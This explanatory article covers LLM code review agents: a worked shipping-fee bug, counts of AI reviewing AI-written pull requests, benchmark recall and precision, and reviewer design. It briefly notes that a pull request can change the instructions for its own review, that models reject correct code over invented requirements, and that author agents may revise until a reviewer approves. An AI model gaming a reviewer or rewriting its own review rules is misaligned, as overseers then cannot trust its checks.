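# Automated code review agents: what they should check, whether that includes tests, and the risks of using a language model as reviewer

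## What is an automated code review agent, and how common is it?

An automated code review agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a proposed change to a program and reports problems in it before the change enters the shared code. It can use tools to open other files, search the project and, in some products, run commands. Programmers have reviewed one another's changes for decades to catch defects and make sure more than one person understands the code. A language model can now do some of that reviewing, and often a language model also wrote the change and the tests meant to show that it works.

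An author agent writes a change, and a review agent examines a change written by someone else or in another session. Anyone who sets up a review agent has to decide what it should check, whether that includes tests, and how much to trust its approval when the author and reviewer may make the same kinds of mistakes.

### One pull request from task to merge

Suppose that a web shop charges 5 euros for shipping on every order, and its owner gives an author agent this task: "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free." That sentence is a specification, a statement of what the code should do. (A specification can also be executable, for instance a set of tests that someone wrote before the code.) The agent opens the right file, edits one function and adds a test:

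```diff
 def shipping_fee(total):
+    if total > 100:
+        return 0
     return 5

+def test_shipping_fee():
+    assert shipping_fee(150) == 0
+    assert shipping_fee(40) == 5
```

The lines with a plus sign are new, and a minus sign would mark lines that the agent removed. Together, the added and removed lines form the diff. The agent submits the diff with a short description as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that people and programs can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code.

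A test runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the results. This one uses orders of 150 and 40 euros. Its `assert` lines are the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the code's behaviour is right. The author agent chose the inputs and the expected answers, so if it had misread the task, the oracle could well contain the same misreading.

Opening the pull request starts the automatic deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time on the same code. A linter scans the code for suspicious or untidy patterns, a test runner executes the tests, and everything passes. Many projects also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Here coverage is 100%, because the 150-euro order goes through the new branch, the 40-euro order skips it, and between them every line runs.

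The code is still wrong. For an order of exactly 100 euros, the condition `total > 100` is false, so the customer pays 5 euros for shipping that should be free. Coverage can miss this error because it records only which lines ran, not which inputs were tested.

Hidden tests, which judge the author agent's work and which it cannot see, could expose the mistake. A test that expects a fee of 0 at exactly 100 euros would fail. Benchmarks for coding agents commonly use hidden tests, but a small shop probably has none, so it has to rely on the reviewer. A review agent that compares the diff with the task can find `> 100` in the code where the task has "100 euros or more", and post a comment on that line. In this case the owner reads the comment, has the author agent write `>=` and add a test for 100, and merges the result. Another owner might merge without opening the diff.

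### What a review agent does

GitHub and Anthropic, which develops Claude, both document their review agents in some detail. The two products work in roughly the same way.

With Anthropic's *Code Review*, an administrator chooses whether a review runs only when a pull request opens, when it opens and after every push (each upload of new changes), or only when someone asks for it in a comment. GitHub offers similar choices for its reviewer, Copilot code review. Unless someone has turned on reviews of new pushes, Copilot reviews a pull request only once, and anything the author agent adds later gets no AI review until someone requests one.

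Next the agent gathers context, because a diff alone rarely shows whether a change is right. For the shipping function, it would help to see the task and every place in the shop's code that calls the function. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) describes how the model uses tools to fetch related code, the directory structure and references as needed. Copilot can also use issue trackers and internal documentation if the project has connected them. Copilot and Anthropic's product both read instruction files from the repository, the project's store of code. A team can use these files to require, for example, that log lines not contain email addresses. Anthropic's product gives a file of review instructions priority over its default guidance. Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a way to try out new instructions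 before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the rules for its own review.

The reviewer then searches for problems. Anthropic runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. By default, they report bugs that would break a running product and leave out formatting and missing test coverage. With those settings, they should report the faulty comparison in the shipping function but not the missing test at 100 euros. GitHub uses a mix of models that customers cannot change, though they can choose between two levels of effort.

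The search produces candidate defects, some of which are false alarms. In Anthropic's product, a verification step checks the candidates against the actual behaviour of the code, and the system then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. A strict filter saves developers from reading many false alarms, but it can also discard a real defect.

Finally, the agent posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary. Anthropic's reviewer does not approve or block pull requests. By default, Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which neither approves the pull request nor requests changes, but a setting now in preview lets its approval count like a colleague's.

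The amount of work behind an AI review varies widely. Anthropic says its reviews take 20 minutes and cost 15 to 25 dollars on average. GitHub estimates that the model's part of a Copilot review costs between 5 cents and 5 dollars. Counts of AI reviews, including those below, don't distinguish cheap reviews from expensive ones.

### Linters, test runners and graders

A linter applies fixed rules to the text of the code, so it doesn't flag the condition `total > 100`, which is valid code. A review agent can compare that condition with an English description of what the code should do, which ordinary linters don't do, but it may flag the line on one run and not on the next.

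A test runner executes the code, so its results are evidence of what the program does, but only for the inputs someone chose and the checks someone wrote. A review agent works mainly by reading the code. It can point out a problem with an input nobody tried, but the finding is unconfirmed until someone checks it. GitHub sells rule-based analysis and coverage measurement as a separate product that complements Copilot's reviews, and advises customers to add a human review as well.

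A review agent is harder to distinguish from a grader. Researchers often have a language model score an answer or pick the better of two, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge", and developers use such scores to rank or train models. A score can be useful without any explanation, whereas a review agent has to state where the problem is and why it matters so that a person or an author agent can fix it. But every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready for approval, and a team is using the reviewer as a grader if it has its author agent revise the code until that assessment is positive.

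### How often AI reviews AI-written code

Author agents have quickly become common. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Review agents are common too. In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot did more than one in five of all code reviews on the site. Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly all its own pull requests, and reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. These review figures come from vendors describing their own products, and they don't show how often an agent wrote the code under review.

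Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) give the largest count of pull requests both written and reviewed by AI, in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces that identify an AI product, such as a standard line that Claude Code adds to its work or an account that only the vendor controls. They found 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had received at least one AI review. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145 of these. A different product had reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that the product that wrote them had also reviewed. Nearly all of these cases are recent, with fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third.

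The pattern differs sharply between products:

| Product that wrote the pull request | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by a different product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GitHub) | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin (Cognition) | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 10 | 2,042 |

Copilot's reviews of its own agent's work make up 80% of the same-product total, so that total reflects one vendor's product design more than any general habit among developers. Some of those reviews may also have been limited, because until GitHub (2026) announced a change in August 2026, Copilot gave its own agent's pull requests only a limited review when the review was requested automatically.

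The counts are lower bounds. They miss agents that leave no recognisable trace, and some ways of merging remove the traces that other agents leave. They also exclude private repositories and any review done inside a conversation with a coding agent, which, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out, leaves no record on the pull request. The data end before the steep rise of summer 2026.

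The 8.8% differs because the gaps affect both its numerator and its denominator. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb began with 4.56 million candidate pull requests and excluded 38% of them, nearly all because only the branch name suggested that an agent had written them. If agents did write those, and other agents reviewed them more or less often than the rest, the true share would be correspondingly higher or lower. The 8.8% therefore applies only to pull requests whose authorship the researchers could establish.

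These figures also don't show how often a model reviews its own code. A product combines models, instructions and tools. GitHub lets users choose a model when they ask Copilot to change a pull request, but GitHub chooses the models for Copilot's reviews, so "Copilot reviewing Copilot" may involve two different models. Two competing products can also run on the same model. Nor do the comments establish whether products review their own work more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products, but the pull requests in the two groups may differ in size, language and project, and a minority of heavily commented ones accounts for most of the gap.

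Selvanayagam and Ghaleb looked only at AI reviews, so a person may have read any of these changes too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers both human and AI reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, all from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that had one, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 31% by both AI and people, and 10% only by people. AI had therefore reviewed about 35% of the whole sample, four times the share in Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's larger dataset. Popular projects may use more review tools, and the two teams identified agents differently, so neither percentage can be used as a general rate.

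The lack of a recorded review is weak evidence that nobody reviewed a change, because a maintainer can read it and merge it without leaving a comment. Raida and Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer both reviewed and added to the pull request in 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

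Most company code is private, so the evidence for companies comes from a survey. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure does not conflict with the 8.8% because it is a share of respondents, not of pull requests. A respondent whose organisation does this once a month counts the same as one whose organisation does it all day.

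The 47% warrants some caution because CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an independent AI reviewer and benefits from the impression that agents are checking their own work. The same survey found that human review remains the norm, with 82% saying that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. That review is not always thorough, as 58% said that they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests, which the faulty shipping function would have done.

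## How well do review agents find defects?

A review agent can miss a real defect, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a defect that isn't there. Recall is the share of real defects that the agent reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. An agent that reports everything faintly suspicious tends to have high recall and low precision, and one that reports only near-certain defects tends to have the reverse, so neither figure means much alone.

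### A worked case

Suppose that an agent reviews 200 changes, of which 20 are defective. It has a recall of 60%, and it raises false alarms on 15% of the 180 sound changes:

| | Agent reports a defect | Agent reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| All changes | 39 | 161 | 200 |

Only 12 of the 39 reports are real, which gives a precision of 31%. The precision is this low, even though the agent raises no report on 85% of the sound changes, because sound changes outnumber defective ones nine to one. If 80 of the 200 changes were defective, the same agent would make 48 true reports and 18 false ones, and its precision would be 73%. A team therefore can't assume that an agent will be as precise on the team's code as it was on someone else's.

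Eight of the 161 changes without a report are defective, so a clean review from this agent only halves the risk of a defect, from 10% to 5%.

An agent may leave several comments on one change, so most studies calculate precision per comment. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the actual defects, which nobody has. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from using different sources for their lists.

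### Do agents find what human reviewers found?

One option is to collect the problems that human reviewers raised. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, did this for a test set called c-CRAB. They started with 1,313 review comments on 671 open-source pull requests and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A language model discarded comments that did not name a specific, checkable problem, such as questions and praise. This left 595 comments.
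2. A language model wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code that the human reviewer saw, and pass on the code after its author had dealt with the comment. This worked for 481 comments.
3. A coding agent tried to fix the original code with the human comment as guidance and without seeing the test. If it never produced a fix that passed, the researchers dropped the comment.

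The final set has 234 comments, each with a test, from 184 pull requests. To score a review agent, the researchers had it review every pull request, gave its comments to the same coding agent, and ran the tests on the revised code. A test that passes suggests that the agent's comments led to the change the human reviewer wanted. They tried three commercial tools and the open-source PR-Agent:

| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Passed among tests that run the code | Passed among tests that inspect its text |
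|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%), counting a test as passed if at least one tool passed it. Even so, two people who judged 92 of the tools' comments on six randomly chosen pull requests found 84% useful.

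Both results can be true because 41.5% is a share of the human reviewers' concerns and 84% is a share of the tools' comments. An agent that finds five real problems the human overlooked, but misses the one the human raised, makes five useful comments and still scores zero on c-CRAB. The tools commented more than people did on robustness and tests, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. The 84% is not precision as the worked case uses the term, because "useful" comments include suggested improvements as well as defects. It also comes from a small sample of six pull requests.

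Human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB only because the third step removed every comment that had failed to guide the coding agent to a passing fix. Of the 481 comments before this step, 234 were left, so the human comments would have scored 49% on all 481. Nobody ran the tools on the discarded comments, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the tools and the human reviewers would remain.

The tests are also stricter than they may sound, because 82% of them inspect the text of the code without running it. In one pull request, a human reviewer warned that a database field's 200-character limit might be too low and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 characters or adding a note to the documentation. The test looks for the name of the unlimited type, so Claude Code's comment counted as a failure. On the 42 tests that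 do run the code, three tools tied at 38.1%, and Codex reached that score with a quarter as many comments as Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues published c-CRAB in March 2026, so its scores apply to products from early 2026 or before. They did not report which models the tools used, and developers have replaced their leading models more than once since then.

### Do agents find bugs that people confirmed later?

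Human review comments are an imperfect list of defects, because reviewers overlook bugs and also request changes that are matters of taste. The alternative is to trace bugs that developers eventually fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. An agent then gets credit for finding a bug even if the original reviewers missed it.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a well-known collection of bugs in open-source Python projects. It used each project's version history to find the change that introduced the faulty lines, and used a language model to remove bugs that a reviewer could not reasonably have spotted. In the main set of 174 pull requests, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in a single pass and 33% when it had to recheck its own review for missed bugs. The smaller GPT-5-mini rose from 18% to 28%.

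*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the study, appeared in November with more models, and its best systems still found only about a third of the bugs. Today's agents may do better, because the study used GPT-5.2, which is about a year old, and its agents had no tools, so they could not open other files or run anything. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product also included in the study, found just 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful.

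Newer models with tools do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a set of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one known bug. Reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest had surfaced afterwards. Each agent received a working copy of the project that it could search and run, and no hint that a bug existed. Three language models then judged whether any of the agent's five most serious findings matched the bug. The results below average the two kinds of bug:

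| Model | Bug among the top five findings | Bug is the first finding | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 42% | 6.3 |

The top and bottom rows are only five months apart. Much of the rise from 48% to 72% came from Opus 5 reporting nearly three times as many findings as Opus 4.6. If each model could report only the finding it ranked first, the rise would be from 36% to 42%. The study did not count false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra findings would waste much of developers' time.

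Opus 5 found 72% of the bugs in a sample split evenly between bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed. It found 80% of the first group and 64% of the second, so the agent and the reviewers together would have caught 82%. The agent's 72% is not comparable with the reviewers' 50%, because the researchers fixed the reviewers' figure by splitting the sample evenly.

Agents did worse on large diffs, less severe bugs and bugs that aren't visible in the diff. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 pull requests, which came from two private repositories at one large company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source set, and that difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The models had never seen the private code in training, but they may have seen the open-source projects and their later fixes. A company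 with a large private codebase should probably expect results closer to those from the private repositories.

### Results for late-2026 models

GitHub's ReviewBench test set covers 219 pull requests in 19 programming languages. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub gathered its list of known problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then checked them against a common standard. GitHub used ReviewBench to test GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two models from the autumn of 2026. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup found 61.3% of the critical bugs and the two models together found 66.2%. These figures don't show that the newer models are worse than Opus 5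 was in the study by Yang and colleagues, because the two sets contain different bugs and GitHub's figures cover only critical ones.

Anthropic has compared several generations of its models on a related task, finding bugs in existing code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company gave the models the source code of four projects from before developers fixed 21 known logic bugs. A model counted as finding a bug if it produced an input that made the unfixed and fixed versions behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

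Part of that improvement may come from memory. When Anthropic asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the scores were zero, one and five, which is still a clear improvement but far from a perfect score. The models also had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 attempts in each run, far more than a reviewer gets on a pull request.

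In the same experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found many more bugs when the researchers told it what the code was supposed to do. It found 11 of the 21 bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when it was also given the rule the code was meant to obey.

### How often do agents raise false alarms?

Precision is difficult to measure for a different reason. A comment that matches none of the labelled bugs may still be right. In the first version of CR-Bench, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 3.6% in a single pass, but a language-model judge rated 84% of the same comments useful. The precision is so low because each pull request has only one labelled bug and the agent left seven or eight comments on each. Even if it had found every labelled bug, its precision could not have been much higher than 13%.

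The second version stopped reporting precision but kept the usefulness rate. That measure also has problems. The judge is told to label a comment as noise only if it is really unhelpful, and three professional developers who labelled 60 of the comments often disagreed with each other. ReviewBench reports precision both against its list alone and with credit for extra findings that an AI judge accepts.

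Researchers also disagree about how much precision an agent must give up to gain recall. In the first version of CR-Bench, having GPT-5.2 take a second look at its own review raised recall by six percentage points but lowered the share of useful comments from 84% to 66%. In the second version, a second look improved both measures for every model. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) found a trade-off between precision and recall across tools. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was among the setups that found 23% to 29% of the problems on the paper's list, with a precision of only 7% to 8%. With Opus 4.8, it found 13% with a precision of 16%. A more conservative tool, which discards comments that the diff contradicts, found 12% to 20% with a precision of 25% to 38%. Opus 4.8 had lower recall than Opus 4.6 in this paper but higher recall in the study by Yang and colleagues, who ran the models in a different tool,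 so the model alone is a poor guide to how a reviewer will behave.

The cleanest way to measure false alarms is to show a model code that is known to be correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 small programming tasks from three standard collections and paired each with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked five models whether each solution met the written requirement, without letting them run it. One version of the question asked for just a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the error rates on HumanEval, a collection of short Python functions:

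| Model | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with explanation | False alarms: with explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
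| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

(Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a "false negative". For a reviewer, it is a false alarm.)

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, and every model rejected more when it also had to explain and fix. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer when they had to explain but not fix. Rates were higher on MBPP, another of the three collections, where the longest prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 35.9% to 87.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 58.5% to 62.3%.

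In the worked case, a reviewer that rejected sound changes at GPT-4o's rate of 73.2% would reject 132 of the 180. Even if it caught all 20 defective changes, its precision would be only 13%.

Judging by the models' explanations, nearly half of the wrong rejections rested on a claim that the logic was faulty, usually without an example that would show the fault. Another 14% rested on a requirement that the model had made up, 13% on a supposed error at a boundary value, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Reviewers have good reason to look for boundary errors, since the shipping function with `total > 100` contained one. But the models apparently took the fact that such errors are common as evidence that the code they were reviewing had one.

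Jin and Chen then tested a remedy. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while misses rose slightly in most cases. Checking a complaint by running the code is a sound idea, but these gains depend on good existing tests. Teams rarely have such tests for new code, and if they do, the tests would catch many of the bugs without a reviewer.

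Current agents probably have different error rates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old. The models also had to judge every program without running it, whereas a deployed reviewer can check possible defects and leave out those with weak evidence. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow behaviour that differs from the reference solution. The finding more likely to apply to current agents is that asking for explanations and fixes can make a model stricter without making it more accurate, so a team that changes its reviewer's prompt should check the effect on code it knows to be correct.

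### What companies report about their own reviewers

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its researchers argue that developers stop using a noisy reviewer, and that a reviewer nobody uses catches nothing. They want a finding to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, and so they try to maximise this quantity:

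P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a report takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. At the 31% precision of the worked case, the average report saves 0.31 × 60 − 5 − 0.69 × 10, or about 7 minutes. So a reviewer that is usually wrong can still save time if each real bug it catches saves enough. If a real finding saves only 15 minutes, the average report loses about 7 minutes, which is a good reason to leave out minor issues.

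OpenAI also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code than when it saw only the diff. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

The companies' main figures, however, measure how developers respond to the comments. At OpenAI, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Anthropic's reviewer raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, and the company says that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The reviewer found issues in 84% of Anthropic's pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines.

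*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of a review agent in daily use. It covers a year in which a tool built by Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, left over 54,000 comments across more than 1,900 repositories. Developers resolved 38.7% of the tool's comments by changing the code, compared with 44.45% of human comments. Both figures come from a single week in July 2025, and the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Atlassian also trained a filter on past comments to predict whether a new comment would lead to a code change. The filter should remove vague remarks, but it also selects comments by the same measure that Atlassian uses to evaluate the tool.

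Pull requests with comments from RovoDev took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and had an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45. Atlassian did not assign the comments at random, so the two groups may already have differed. Both measures also fell across the company after the tool was introduced, which makes it more likely that the tool had some effect. Fewer human comments could mean that the tool saved reviewers some routine work or that they looked less carefully, and the study did not measure how many defects went undetected.

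Acceptance is an imperfect measure of whether a comment is correct. A developer may change a line because that is quicker than arguing, and an author agent may follow whatever the reviewer suggests. A developer may also ignore a real defect because it isn't worth fixing. The absence of a complaint is even weaker evidence that a comment is correct. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues noticed that engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on comments, and if Anthropic's engineers are similar, they would leave most false alarms unmarked. The 1% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the share of wrong findings.

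None of these figures include the bugs that agents miss. Gemini Code Assist would score well on most of them because 78% of its comments were useful, yet it missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, which would be the right kind of evidence, but they give no number. They also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

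GitHub publishes estimates of Copilot's recall in live use. Copilot now offers three levels of review, and Help Net Security reports that the cheapest caught an estimated 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19, the middle one 61% at $1.18, and the most thorough 67% at $7.90. The middle level had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. GitHub generally measures recall in live use by how much human review a pull request still needs. If these estimates rely on that method, a bug that both Copilot and human reviewers overlook doesn't count as a miss, and Copilot's recall would appear to rise if people reviewed less.

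A team can measure its own reviewer's recall by collecting bugs it has already fixed, finding the pull requests that introduced them, and checking how many of those bugs the reviewer catches, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

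## What should the reviewer examine?

A team sets a review agent's scope by deciding how much of the project the agent can read, whether one agent looks for everything or several specialists divide the work, whether the agent also gets a specification, and which kinds of problem it reports. A wider scope usually costs more money or adds false alarms, and it doesn't always reveal more defects.

### The diff alone or the whole repository

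A reviewer that reads only the diff is fast and cheap to run, and the diff is enough to find many problems. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers mark how much of a project a reviewer would need to see to make each of 1,505 valid comments on 200 pull requests. The diff was enough for 754 comments, another 518 required the rest of the changed file, and 233 required wider context, such as other files. But GPT-5.2, which saw only the diff and the pull request's title and description, still produced 43% of the comments marked as needing wider context, compared with 51% of those that needed only the diff. A model can apparently often guess what the rest of the code looks like.

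Studies disagree about whether extra context helps, partly because they supply it in different ways. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models three fixed prompts for each of 100 pull requests. The shortest contained the diff and a summary, the second added related code, and the third also added outlines of tests. Every model scored worse with the longer prompts, so Kumar recommends giving reviewers only the diff. But even the longest prompt had 2,500 tokens (word fragments), enough for perhaps 250 lines of code, while the average pull request in the collection changed 281. The models saw very little of the surrounding code and couldn't look anything up.

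An agent with search tools can choose its own context. Trębacz and colleagues got better reviews from GPT-5 when it could search the repository and run code. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened its review agents' access after finding that they needed it to detect a critical bug. But in *AACR-Bench*, agents found far fewer issues than models that saw only the diff. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall fell from 43% to 10%, though its precision rose from 9% to 40%. GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47% to 3%, and its precision rose only from 7% to 10%. All the agents ran in Claude Code and left very few comments, so the drops in recall may reflect that setup's high threshold for commenting more than the value of context.

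*AACR-Bench* also reports that adding three code snippets found by keyword search hurt some models and helped others, but this looks like a labelling error. The recall figures in the main results don't match the paper's own breakdown for the same models. If we match the rows by recall, the snippets changed no model's recall by more than 1.3 percentage points. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding neighbouring code and similar changes raised an exact-match score by 3.76 points when the model had to list every issue, but by only 1.16 when it had to name the main one.

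Access also helps only if the agent uses it. Yang and colleagues tested agents on pull requests with known bugs and found that the agents mostly read and searched. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns. When a prompt urged agents to explore further, bug detection improved by up to 5.8% and the cost rose by only 10%.

How many tokens this reading takes depends on the code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran four review agents, and an agent that fixed their findings, on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 repositories. They repeated this with three models. CodeHealth scores how easy a file is to maintain, from 1 to 10 (one of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells it). Each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, so a typical healthy pull request, at 9.7, would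 take roughly 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8. Agents took more turns on unhealthy code but didn't leave more comments. The association between CodeHealth and token use disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size, so file length probably explains much of the difference.

In the same study, the review agents could search the whole repository, both with and without the change, but could report only problems that the change introduced or exposed. Suppose an old function in the web shop divides by the shipping fee. That was harmless while shipping cost 5 euros on every order, but free shipping makes the function divide by zero. The pull request exposes this bug without changing the line, so the reviewer should report it. Unrelated bugs in the same file are out of scope. This spares the author a list of old faults, but leaves them in place until someone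 looks for them separately.

### One general reviewer or several specialists

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, moved from one AI reviewer to several. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company's engineers first put a diff into a rough prompt and asked a model to find bugs. They got vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

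In the system that replaced this, up to seven specialists review a change at the same time. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Each specialist can search the codebase, and its prompt sets out what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer should report injection vulnerabilities and hardcoded passwords, for example, but not theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions or problems in code that the change doesn't affect.

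A coordinator running on a more expensive model then merges duplicate findings, judges their severity, and drops speculation and nitpicks. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code to check. Finally, it posts a single comment, and it can also approve or block the change.

Larger and security-sensitive changes get more reviewers. A change of up to 10 lines usually gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of 20 cents. Changes of more than 100 lines, and any that touch security-sensitive files, get the full set of specialists, at an average cost of $1.68.

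In 30 days the system completed 131,246 reviews and produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct or how many defects the system missed. It also didn't compare the specialists with a single reviewer that had the same tools and the same lists of what not to report, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from specialisation. Cloudflare gives those lists much of the credit for the low number of findings.

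Its breakdown by specialist is another reason for doubt. The code-quality reviewer, the closest of the seven to a generalist, produced 6,460 of the 7,425 critical findings in the breakdown, or 87%. It ran on more changes than the security reviewer did, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. (Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but by the company's own figures the code-quality reviewer's proportion was 8.6%.)

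Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, made the comparison directly. They took 328 changes to Java code and tested two pairs of systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In one pair, a published system with 18 specialists competed against a single reviewer whose prompt merged theirs. In the other, specialists with one analysis tool each competed against a single agent with all the tools. Language models judged the reviews:

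| Setup | Accurate | Partly accurate | Requests a concrete improvement | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One reviewer, merged prompt | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Specialists with one tool each | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

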